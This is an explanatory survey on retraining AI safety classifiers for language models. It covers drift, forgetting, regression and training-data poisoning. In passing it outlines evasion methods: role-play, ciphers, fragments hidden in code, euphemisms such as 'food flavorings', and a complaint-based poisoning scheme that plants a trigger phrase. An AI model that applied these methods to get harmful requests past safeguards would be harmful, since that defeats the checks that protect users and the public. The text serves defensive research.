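# Regression, forgetting and poisoning in continually updated safety classifiers

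## What safety classifiers do and why they are retrained

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that labels a request to an AI system, the system's response or the whole exchange as safe or unsafe. Companies run these classifiers beside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a language model's own training to refuse dangerous requests can fail. People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, so companies retrain their classifiers. The retrained version may miss attacks that the old one caught, block more harmless requests, or learn an error that an attacker planted in the training data.

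To build most safety classifiers, developers collect thousands of texts, label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train a model to reproduce those labels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this kind of training doesn't include the policy itself, so the model has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. Developers therefore can't edit a rule directly, and to change what the classifier blocks, they usually have to change the examples and train again.

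### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the user's request before the language model receives it, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. Some attacks get past both. For example, an answer that refers to chemical reagents as "food flavorings" looks harmless without the question. To catch such attacks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) replaced Anthropic's separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and answer together.

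*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), also lists guardrails that work inside the language model while it runs. A probe is a small classifier of this kind. It takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes while processing a prompt, so it adds very little computation. Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

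Systems also differ in how they handle flagged requests. Many return a stock refusal. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model answers flagged requests instead. This makes a mistaken flag less disruptive for the user, though still annoying.

### Why the classifier changes more often than the model

Retraining a frontier language model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months behind the newest jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) gives this as the main reason to keep detection in a separate classifier, which operators can update far more often. Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, sells one such classifier, a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that can run beside language models many times bigger. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026)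 reports that a mostly automated process adapts this guardrail to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process.

Anthropic did the same in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the fix as an improved classifier that targets the reported behaviour. The company could return Fable 5 to service within weeks of the report, without waiting for a new model.

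The ability to update often does not mean that every operator does. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model, and the version it documented in June 2026, in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), still dated from September 2024. (That says little about the classifiers OpenAI runs inside its own products.)

Sometimes a classifier has to be retrained because the language model has changed. Some classifiers take the model's internal representations as input, and those representations change when the model is updated. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that even minimal model updates can silently break such classifiers, and recommends mandatory retraining after every model update.

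### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier usually computes a score *s(x)* for each input *x*, typically between 0 and 1, where a higher score means greater confidence that the input is unsafe. The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the system blocks the input when *s(x)* > *t*. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation*, the model gives a frame from a war film 0.86 for violence, which it flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not.

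Two rates measure how often the verdicts are wrong:

- The false positive rate is the number of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, divided by all harmless inputs.
- The false negative rate is the number of unsafe inputs that the classifier lets through, divided by all unsafe inputs.

Both are shares, so even a small one can mean many requests on a busy service. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and its classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier blocks 10,000 harmless requests every day. If 1,000 unsafe requests arrive on the same day and it catches 950 of them, it blocks 10,950 requests in total, and fewer than one in eleven is unsafe. This is why operators care about tenths and hundredths of a percent. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of traffic and that their newer one flags 0.05%. On 10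 million requests, that would be 38,000 refused and 5,000 flagged.

With a lower threshold *t*, the classifier catches more unsafe requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The table continues the example with invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | False negative rate | Unsafe requests let through per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 100,000 | 1% | 10 |
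| 0.80 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The best row to choose depends on how harmful it is to miss a dangerous request and how harmful it is to block a benign one. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, and gave the heaviest weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Anthropic was more willing to accept false alarms with Fable 5, and set a wide "safety margin" in which the classifier blocks requests that are probably benign. According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of requests in a category it regards as low-risk, which includes testing web encryption protocols for research.

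Retraining can reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms at once, which adjusting a threshold cannot do. In a test on gambling, Sangfor's original guardrail missed 57% of harmful requests and flagged 18% of harmless ones. After retraining, Ming and colleagues measured rates of about 1% and 1.5%. Because the test set was built around gambling, these rates can't be used to estimate the number of errors in a day's traffic. Retraining also changes the model's scores, so an old threshold may no longer have the same effect. OpenAI warns developers that rules built on its moderation scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

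### Drift

Drift is change over time in the attacks or harmless traffic that a classifier receives. It can make an unchanged classifier perform worse than its test results, which reflect the traffic at the time its developers collected the data. Drift has three sources, which degrade a classifier in different ways.

New forms of attack put a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar style. Sangfor's customers encountered requests rewritten in classical Chinese, framed as role-play, or disguised in mathematical symbols. The text of these requests no longer resembled anything in the training data. As such changes accumulate, a detector that isn't retrained misses more attacks. One that Piet and colleagues trained once and did not update went from missing 0.2% of attacks to missing 5.5% within nine months.

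By contrast, requests in new harm categories use ordinary wording, but their subject is unfamiliar to the classifier. A bank using Sangfor's guardrail noticed that it let through requests for help with gambling. The requests didn't look like attacks, so a filter that searches for odd-looking text would have missed them too. Operators also add to their lists of harms as new concerns come up. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard family of guard models began with six categories and later moved to a list of 13 hazards.

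Harmless traffic also changes, which is easy to overlook because no attacker is involved. As people get used to a chatbot, they find new uses for it, such as pasting in longer documents. Kramár and colleagues found that one common type of probe raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Some harmless requests also closely resemble harmful ones. A security engineer asking how an exploit works may write almost the same prompt as a criminal, so growth in legitimate security work can raise the number of false positives even if the classifier treats each request as it did before.

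In all three cases, the right answer for any given input stays the same. Piet and colleagues assume this when they define the problem, allowing the mix of inputs to shift but keeping each input's label fixed. A policy change can make the right answer different for the same input. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent sending a document, which one application permits and another forbids. Labels can also change over time within a single product. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it in August 2026. Users can now ask questions about a lab result that the June version would probably have blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in testing.

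After a change like that, some of the stored training examples and test cases carry the wrong label, and the developers have to find and relabel them. Otherwise the old data will pull the new classifier back towards the old policy. Some guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, avoid part of this work by taking the written policy as an input each time they run. But gpt-oss-safeguard is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, so developers still have reason to retrain.

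### One update round

An update round runs from the discovery of new failures to the release of a new version. A customer, an outside researcher, or an employee whose job is to attack the company's own system may find these failures. Anthropic pays attention to all three sources and has opened a programme through which researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. A round can also start with many complaints that the classifier blocked harmless requests.

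The team then builds training data. A handful of reported attacks is too few to learn from, so developers usually write or generate many variants and add harmless examples on the same topic or in the same style. Without the harmless examples, if role-play appears in the training data only in attacks, the classifier may flag all role-play as unsafe. A person or another model labels each example.

The developers then train a new version, either by continuing from the current one or by starting again from a base model. They test it on the new attack, on older attacks and on harmless traffic. If it passes, they release it, though some first do a shadow run, in which the new version scores live traffic but its scores have no effect. After release, they monitor what the classifier blocks and what it misses, and use the failures they find in the next round. If the release performs badly, they can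 roll back to an earlier version.

At Sangfor, a person spends about two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples. Generating about 4,000 training samples takes about five hours, checking and selecting them takes three, and training takes six. Anthropic's biology update took several weeks, much of it spent rewriting rules and consulting experts. Computation is a small part of the work when the main difficulty is deciding what the classifier should block.

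### Regression, forgetting and poisoning

Things can go wrong at each step of the round, and three terms describe the failures that matter most here.

A regression is any behaviour that was right in the old version and is worse in the new one, whatever the cause. Developers detect regressions by comparing the two versions during testing, or after release if the tests missed them. For example, the new classifier in Anthropic's June update blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic knew about the extra flags and accepted them, so a regression need not be an accident.

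An improved average can hide regressions. Suppose a new version corrects 100 of the old one's mistakes on a test set but makes 60 new ones. The error count drops by 40, but the new version misclassifies 60 inputs that the old version classified correctly, which are called negative flips. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that teams check after every change whether existing safety guarantees still hold, and a single average is not enough to show this.

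Forgetting is a regression in which training on newer data makes a classifier worse at detecting earlier attack classes. For example, a classifier might reliably catch role-play jailbreaks in March. In June its developers continue training it only on encoded requests, such as harmful questions written in a cipher. This training changes the same parameters that detected role-play, and the new data contains no role-play examples to correct the decline. By July the old role-play prompts get past the classifier again, even though nobody attacked the training process and every label in the June data was correct.

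Poisoning does involve an attacker, and it enters earlier, while the operator is collecting failures and building data. The attacker places chosen examples in the training set so that the trained model makes errors the attacker can use. For example, a service might learn from user complaints about wrongly blocked prompts, and an attacker might file hundreds of complaints about harmful prompts that all contain the same rare phrase. If the operator accepts the complaints and labels the prompts safe, the next version may learn to treat the phrase as a sign of safety, and the attacker can then add it to any harmful prompt to help it get past the classifier.

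Unlike forgetting, poisoning may not show up in ordinary tests, because the old test cases do not contain the trigger phrase and the new version can pass them all. It is better to stop it when examples are collected. At Sangfor, a person confirms each new threat before any training starts. Ming and colleagues say they deliberately accept the delay because this check keeps the examples clean and makes the process hard to poison.

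## How newly found attacks become training data

An update round starts with attacks that the current classifier misses, and operators find few of them. When testers attacked an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000 queries. An attack was high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction. Because such attacks are rare, operators collect them from several sources, then use language models to write many variants of the ones they find.

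### Where fresh examples come from

The sources differ in who controls the text that may end up in the training set.

| Source | Who writes the text | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hired red team | Paid testers | Who takes part and which questions they try to get answered |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers | The rules, the rewards and sometimes who may enter |
| Automated attack generation | The operator's own language model | The instructions, the starting examples and the filters |
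| Customer reports | Customers or their users | Which reports to accept |
| Live traffic | Anyone who can use the service | Which conversations to select and label |
| Public forums and datasets | Anyone who posts | Which sites and datasets to collect |

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report an attack instead of selling or using it. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a subject. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the top reward comes to $520 an hour if a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a good one.

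In live traffic, the operator has to notice attacks on its own. Anthropic runs additional classifiers on past conversations. These can be slower and more accurate than the ones that block requests, because no user is waiting for the result. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these additional classifiers can find jailbreaks that worked and show how often the real-time classifier blocks harmless requests. The company also has outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

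Operators have the most control over attacks that their own models generate, but those attacks tend to resemble the examples the models were given. Reports from outsiders are more likely to contain something new, but outsiders also choose the exact words that the classifier may later train on, which makes poisoning possible.

### From one attack to a thousand examples

A classifier that trains on one reported jailbreak may learn little more than its wording. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, introduced proliferation as a way around this. Their method has three steps:

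1. Observe a few successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for example through human review, but not quickly enough to stop it.
2. Proliferate them. A language model receives one observed jailbreak and a different harmful goal. It summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak, then writes a new prompt that applies this strategy to the new goal. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy.
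3. Update the defence with the observed attacks, the generated ones and a set of harmless prompts.

They compared five ways to carry out the last step:

- Guard fine-tuning continues the training of an existing safety classifier, in this case Meta's Llama Guard 2.
- The embedding method turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a simple classifier on those numbers.
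- Guard few-shot leaves the safety classifier unchanged but shows it the five stored attacks most similar to the prompt it is checking.
- The regex method has a language model write text patterns that match known attacks, and blocks any prompt that fits a pattern.
- The defence prompt method adds a short reminder to the user's prompt before the protected model answers it.

To test these methods, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six attack strategies. They also made a variant of each strategy and kept it out of training to imitate attackers who adapt. For example, the cipher attacks available for training used number codes or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, while the unseen variant used Morse code. A third test measured how often the updated system refused harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

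Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on observed strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants, averaged over three protected models. If 500 of 1,000 attacks of each kind had worked before the update, 2 attacks using observed strategies and 32 using unseen variants would still work after it. The regex method also did well on observed attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more when the attacks changed form.

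Most of this improvement depended on proliferation. When Peng and colleagues trained on only the one observed example of each strategy, repeated to match the size of the generated dataset, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the seen and unseen tests. With 1,000 generated attempts per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. Using a better model to write the variants helped less consistently than generating more of them.

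Fine-tuning seems to cause few extra refusals of harmless prompts. After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold so that the system refused about as often as before, and refusals on WildChat rose only slightly. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and they point out that part of the good result may come from the classifier adapting to that collection. Refusals might rise more on other traffic.

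Proliferation can also produce wrong labels. When asked to turn one jailbreak into a request for bomb-making instructions, the language model instead wrote a request for a homemade device that gives a community a warning signal. Peng and colleagues found many variants that had lost the original meaning. If such a prompt stays in the training set as an attack, the classifier learns to block a harmless request. If an attacker plants a phrase in one submitted jailbreak, proliferation can also spread it to hundreds of examples.

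Peng and colleagues trained on all six strategies at once, so their results show how quickly a classifier can learn a new attack, but not whether it still catches that attack after several more updates.

### How Anthropic has used it

By May 2025, Anthropic had made proliferation part of its official plan for responding to jailbreaks and had tried it on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It split the prompts by date, trained on variants of the first half and tested on the second. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is closer to real use than a benchmark with six known strategies, because the test attacks came later than the training ones. Still, many of the later attacks probably came from the same testers refining the same ideas, so a wholly new technique would be harder to stop.

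The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, although putting it into production could take days. Its false positive rate on biology questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was 21.5%, up from 17.9%.

These figures come from an offline experiment. In its two 2025 documents, Anthropic commits to using such methods within days to weeks of finding a jailbreak, but does not say how many production updates relied on proliferation. Sangfor's update process also relies on generated samples, so at least one commercial product uses the general approach.

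Proliferation doesn't help when the classifier lacks the information it needs. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful question into fragments, hide them among the functions of a computer program and tell the language model to reassemble them. The "food flavorings" attack raises the same problem because a classifier that reads only the answer doesn't see the question, however many examples it is trained on. Anthropic dealt with both attack classes by switching to its exchange classifier, which had 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the earlier rate.

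### Changing weights, rules or stored examples

Fine-tuning changes a classifier's weights. Developers can also keep the weights fixed and change the written rules the classifier follows or the set of past attacks it can look up. Three systems from 2026 show how these choices work when updates are largely automatic.

Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, update written rules. A general-purpose language model reads each rule and decides whether a conversation breaks it. To find gaps, Lattice also runs a broad safety check on every conversation, and looks for cases that the broad check flags and the specific rules miss. A second model then writes attacks around each gap, and Lattice broadens, narrows, merges or adds rules in response. On 100 conversations about ethics, it found 8 gaps, generated 24 test attacks and made 5 rule updates. Its F1 score rose from 86% to 93%. (F1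 combines the share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful with the share of harmful conversations that the system flags. It is high only when both are high.)

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates its stored examples. The system compares each request with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. If the request passes, it compares the model's answer with about 900 answers from successful jailbreaks. It also searches the web for new datasets and papers. When it misses an attack in the request but catches it in the answer, it adds the request to its store. In a test that began with an empty store and no web material, the share of attacks it detected in the request rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts.

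*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the classifier's weights and trains an automated attacker alongside it. The attacker expands its pool of strategies from 50 to 200 by collecting ideas from public sources and combining or altering old ones. In each of 20 rounds, it disguises prompts in ways that fool the current classifier, which then trains on them. The final classifier caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine benchmarks. A classifier trained on a fixed set of attacks from the finished attacker caught 89.6%, so it helps to generate attacks against the classifier as it changes.

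Rules and stored examples are easier to inspect and undo than changes to a model's weights. An engineer can read a rule that causes false alarms or delete a stored prompt, but can't pick out the weights that a particular training example changed. Adding a stored prompt also leaves the earlier ones in place. These systems can still regress. Lattice reduced 23 rules to 6 while building its first set, and any such merger could drop the wording that caught an older attack.

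They can also be slower and cost more to run. GuardrailAgent calls a language model several times per request, taking about 7 seconds to check the request and another 4 to check the answer. Chang and colleagues estimate the price at $0.006 to $0.009 per query. At 10 million requests a day, that would be $60,000 to $90,000. The results also depend on the underlying model. When Chang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, detection in the request fell from 93.1% to 85.6%.

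### Attacks that automatic updates cannot find

Lattice can discover an attack only if its broad safety check flags it. If both the broad check and the specific rules miss an attack, the system records nothing and the rules don't change. Broadhurst and colleagues used a dataset of conversations about social and ethical problems, and left tests against sophisticated jailbreaks for future work. The seven-point gain is therefore evidence that the rules can adapt to a new subject, but it doesn't show that they can keep up with determined attackers.

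GuardrailAgent has a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks confirmed to have produced unsafe answers, and the request check missed 13.7% of them. The answer check caught only 15.9% of those misses, so the other 84% would never enter the store through this route. The web search can fill some of the gap, but only after someone has published the attack. The system is also weaker against attacks in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, because the rewritten prompts vary so much that they often don't resemble anything in the store. On two attacks of this type, overall detection ranged from 70% to 91%.

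DARWIN searches more actively, since its attacker can chain up to three strategies. But Qi and colleagues add a new strategy to the pool only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. That filter could reject a difficult cipher that a frontier model can follow but the small model can't. DARWIN also draws its harmful requests from an existing dataset, so it can find new ways to disguise them but wouldn't have discovered that Sangfor's guardrail let through plain questions about gambling.

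All three systems therefore still need people to look for attacks in other ways. When Qi and colleagues tested DARWIN's final classifier on attack families they had kept out of training, 26% of the attacks got through. That was down from 54% at an early stage, but still far too high for an operator to stop looking for new attacks.

### Whether the systems retest old attacks

As a safeguard against bad updates, Lattice restores the old rules if the F1 score falls, but it calculates that score on the current conversations. Broadhurst and colleagues built the original rules from conversations about social situations, and those rules scored 91% on new examples. The researchers report no score on those examples after the ethics update. The rules could have become worse at their original task without triggering the safeguard. Calculating F1 also requires correct labels, which the research dataset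 supplied but live traffic does not.

Chang and colleagues measured GuardrailAgent's detection rate 30 times as it took in new material, and the rate rose steadily. This is some evidence against a general decline. But they report one combined rate for each measurement, which could hide a decline on a single attack class.

DARWIN has the most direct retest. Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the classifier at seven stages, then ran every attacker against every classifier. Later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better than the early classifiers had, so continued training did not undo the earlier gains overall. One likely reason is that the attacker keeps its old strategies and can reuse them in later rounds. An operator who trains only on this month's attacks doesn't get that repeated exposure to old ones. Because the comparison groups attacks by stage, it can't show whether the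 classifier forgot a particular technique.

### Why harmless examples must match the attacks

Every method described so far adds many attacks that share an unusual form, so the classifier may learn to flag the form itself. If a training set contains 1,000 role-play jailbreaks and 1,000 ordinary questions, a classifier can label every example correctly just by checking for role-play. Once developers add several hundred harmless role-play requests, this shortcut produces errors in training, and the classifier has to base its labels on the request inside the role-play.

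Balancing the attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts isn't enough if those prompts are mostly ordinary. Peng and colleagues balanced their training set this way, using WildChat queries not chosen to resemble the attacks. DARWIN disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Each round uses 500 examples, made up of 225 disguised harmless prompts, 25 disguised harmful ones, and the undisguised versions of all 250.

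Qi and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the harmless data. They measured the share of prompts that the classifier let through on two harmless sets, one of everyday questions about the physical world (PIQA) and one of requests that safety systems often refuse by mistake (JBB-Benign).

| Training data | Everyday questions let through | Easily mistaken requests let through |
|---|---|---|
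| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts without disguises | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The versions trained on fewer harmless prompts also caught more harmful ones. A team that looked only at detection would have chosen one of these versions, even though the one trained without harmless prompts blocked three in four of the harmless requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones.

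Harmless training examples need to match the attacks in subject as well as form. Anthropic's rapid-response classifier flagged more GPQA questions, and the company suspected that it had begun to block biology in general. Anthropic proposed adding harmless advanced biology to the training data. Ordinary chat would not have corrected the error, since little of it resembles graduate-level biology.

After disguising the examples, developers also have to check that the harmless ones are still harmless and the attacks are still attacks. In DARWIN, every disguised prompt keeps the label of the prompt it came from, and a separate language model discards it if the meaning has changed. This would catch mistakes like the bomb request that turned into a request for a warning device, provided the checking model detects the change.

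Without such a check, GuardrailAgent flagged a request from a supposed travel guide for a one-day tour of Rome because the request resembled a stored jailbreak. The stored prompt was itself an ordinary request for a travel itinerary, which the system had added from a public collection of jailbreak prompts without anyone reviewing the label.

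## Why training on new attacks can erase detection of old ones

The quickest way to update a classifier for a new attack is to continue training it on labelled examples of that attack alone. The training set is small, and developers don't have to store or recheck old data. But this kind of update is also the most likely to cause forgetting, because the training doesn't penalize the classifier for missing older attacks.

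### What the loss leaves out

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on its training examples. For a classifier with weights *θ* and a training set *D*, the loss is

*L(θ)* = average of *ℓ(s(x), y)* over all examples *(x, y)* in *D*

where *s(x)* is the classifier's score, *y* is the correct label and *ℓ* is the penalty for one example. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient ∇*L(θ)*, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, with a small step size *η*:

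*θ′* = *θ* − *η*∇*L(θ)*

In the earlier example, the June data included no role-play attacks, so those attacks contribute nothing to this average, and the loss doesn't rise when the classifier starts to miss them.

Let *G* be the loss on those older attacks. For a small step, it changes by roughly

*G(θ′)* − *G(θ)* ≈ −*η* ∇*G(θ)* · ∇*L(θ)*

The product of the two gradients is positive when the old and new examples push the weights in similar directions, so the step helps with both. If they push in opposite directions, the product is negative and the classifier gets worse on old attacks. If *D* included the old examples, their losses would grow as the classifier got worse on them, and later steps would correct the damage.

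A classifier with three weights shows two ways this can happen. Its score is *u·r* + *v·e* + *b*, where *r* is 1 if the prompt asks the model to play a character and *e* is 1 if the prompt is encoded. It blocks any prompt that scores above 0. The table gives invented weights before and after two possible June updates.

| Version | *u* | *v* | *b* | Role-play attack | Encoded attack | Ordinary harmless prompt |
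|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 (blocked) | −1 (missed) | −1 (allowed) |
| June, no role-play in the data | 2 | 6 | −3 | −1 (missed) | 3 (blocked) | −3 (allowed) |
| June, only harmless role-play in the data | 0 | 6 | −3 | −3 (missed) | 3 (blocked) | −3 (allowed) |

In the first June update, *r* is 0 in every example, so the gradient for *u* is zero and *u* stays at 2. The classifier misses role-play attacks anyway because training lowered *b*, which affects every prompt.

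In the second update, the developers added harmless role-play requests to reduce false alarms. Role-play now appears only with the label "safe", so training also lowers *u*. Harmless examples that match an old attack in form can therefore make the classifier forget that attack if the training set contains no examples of it.

A real classifier has millions or billions of weights, and few of them serve only one kind of attack. It uses most of its layers for everything it has learned, so training on new data also changes the calculations it makes on old data. Rahman, Wright and Coull make this point about malware detectors in *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (2022).

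### Lost detection or shifted scores

Both June versions miss the role-play attack, but lowering the threshold would fix only the first. In that version, the attack scores −1 and a harmless prompt scores −3, so a threshold of −2 would block the attack and let the harmless prompt through. In the second version, both score −3, so no threshold can separate them.

To find out whether an update only shifted the classifier's scores or made it forget old attacks, a team can compare the two versions at thresholds that give the same false positive rate on the same harmless prompts. Suppose detection of role-play attacks falls from 95% to 60% after an update, and the share of harmless prompts flagged also falls, from 0.1% to 0.02%. The team lowers the threshold until the new version flags 0.1% again. If role-play detection returns to about 95%, the scores had only shifted. If it stays near 60%, the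 classifier has become worse at telling these attacks from harmless prompts and needs more training.

### The standard measure of forgetting

Let *a(t, j)* be the detection rate on attack class *j* after update round *t*. (Here *t* counts rounds and is not the threshold.) Forgetting of class *j* is its best earlier detection rate minus its current one:

*F(t, j)* = max over *s* < *t* of *a(s, j)* − *a(t, j)*

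Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, usually with accuracy as the rate. In the following invented example, the classifier trains each round on one new attack class and no old ones.

| Version after | Role-play | Encoding | Split into code fragments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (role-play) | 95% | 30% | 25% | 50% |
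| Round 2 (encoding) | 80% | 96% | 40% | 72% |
| Round 3 (code fragments) | 35% | 95% | 95% | 75% |

The average rises in every round, but after round 3, forgetting is 95 − 35 = 60 points for role-play and 96 − 95 = 1 point for encoding. An attacker who can choose the technique will use role-play, which now gets through 65% of the time.

The measure averages over the prompts in a class, so it can hide negative flips. It also depends on the threshold, so a version that blocks nearly everything will seem to have forgotten nothing unless the team first matches the false positive rates across versions.

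### Image classifiers that face one attack after another

Some of the clearest measurements of this kind come from image recognition. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to label images correctly even after an attacker had altered them slightly. They introduced four kinds of alteration in sequence:

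1. ℓ2 attacks limit the total size of the change across all pixels.
2. StAdv attacks shift parts of the image by small distances.
3. ℓ∞ attacks limit the change to any single pixel.
4. Recolor attacks change the colours.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the classifier on only the newest attack. The table gives its accuracy on altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. For worst-case accuracy, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack introduced so far.

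| Newest attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | Average of all four | Worst case, known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 69.7% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 37.0% | 41.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 46.7% | 8.0% |
| Recolor | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 42.3% | 2.5% |

After the update for ℓ∞ attacks, average accuracy rose by almost ten points and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 80.9% to 88.0%, but accuracy on StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. A team that looked only at the first two measures would have thought the update a success.

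Forgetting also depended on which attack came next. Training on StAdv reduced accuracy on ℓ2 attacks by 24 points, but then training on ℓ∞ attacks, which also change pixel values directly, restored it. So an old attack can become detectable again without being added back to the training data if a later attack is similar enough.

Dai and colleagues tested two remedies, separately and together. One was to replay earlier attacks during fine-tuning. The other was regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss to discourage some kinds of change. They based their penalty on a bound:

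*L₁(h)* − *L₂(h)* ≤ *M* · average over *x* of [*d₁(x)* + *d₂(x)*] + *D*

Here *L₁* and *L₂* are the losses of a classifier *h* under two attacks, and *h(x)* is its list of logits, the raw scores it gives to each category. The distance *dₖ(x)* is the furthest that attack *k* can move those logits:

*dₖ(x)* = max over *x′* in *Cₖ(x)* of ‖*h(x′)* − *h(x)*‖₂

*Cₖ(x)* is the set of altered images the attack can make from *x*. *M* is a limit on how fast the loss can change with the logits, and *D* accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the number of images grows. The bound holds with high probability.

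If neither attack can move the logits far, the classifier's losses on the two will be similar, so low loss on the new attack implies fairly low loss on the old one. The penalty is *λ* times the average logit distance for the attack currently used in training, with *λ* usually set to 0.5. It doesn't directly limit the distance for an attack no longer used in training, so the bound gives a reason to expect less forgetting but doesn't guarantee it.

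After all four attacks, the methods compared as follows.

| Fine-tuning method | StAdv | Average | Worst case | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 3.9% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Newest attack only, with the penalty | 25.8% | 46.0% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| Replay, one known attack per batch | 44.8% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| Replay, one known attack per batch, with the penalty | 58.5% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
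| Replay, worst known attack for each image | 57.5% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 8.5 |

The penalty reduced forgetting, but even simple replay did better than the penalty alone. Combining the two raised worst-case accuracy by 5.5 points over replay alone, close to the result of the method that used the most compute. Part of this gain came from a better starting point, because Dai and colleagues also used the penalty in the initial training. That classifier already scored 48.2% on StAdv before training on any StAdv attacks, compared with 2.1% without the penalty.

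The basic cause of forgetting should carry over to text, since developers also train guard models by reducing a loss on the examples they supply. The effect of similarity probably carries over too, so an update on one cipher may preserve detection of other ciphers better than detection of role-play attacks.

The bound is harder to apply to jailbreaks and new harm categories. In these experiments, each image attack makes a limited change to a known original, and a program can search for the most damaging change. A jailbreak can replace every word of a request, and there is no comparable set of allowed rewrites to search. A request in a new harm category, such as plain advice on gambling, may not be a disguised version of another request.

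A developer could still try something similar with pairs of plain and disguised prompts, such as those DARWIN generates, by penalising any difference between the classifier's scores for the two prompts. Dai and colleagues did not test this. The size of the effects they found is also a poor guide to what to expect with text, because their best method still got almost two thirds of images wrong in the worst case, and a safety classifier with that error rate would be unusable.

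### Guard models fine-tuned on harmless instructions

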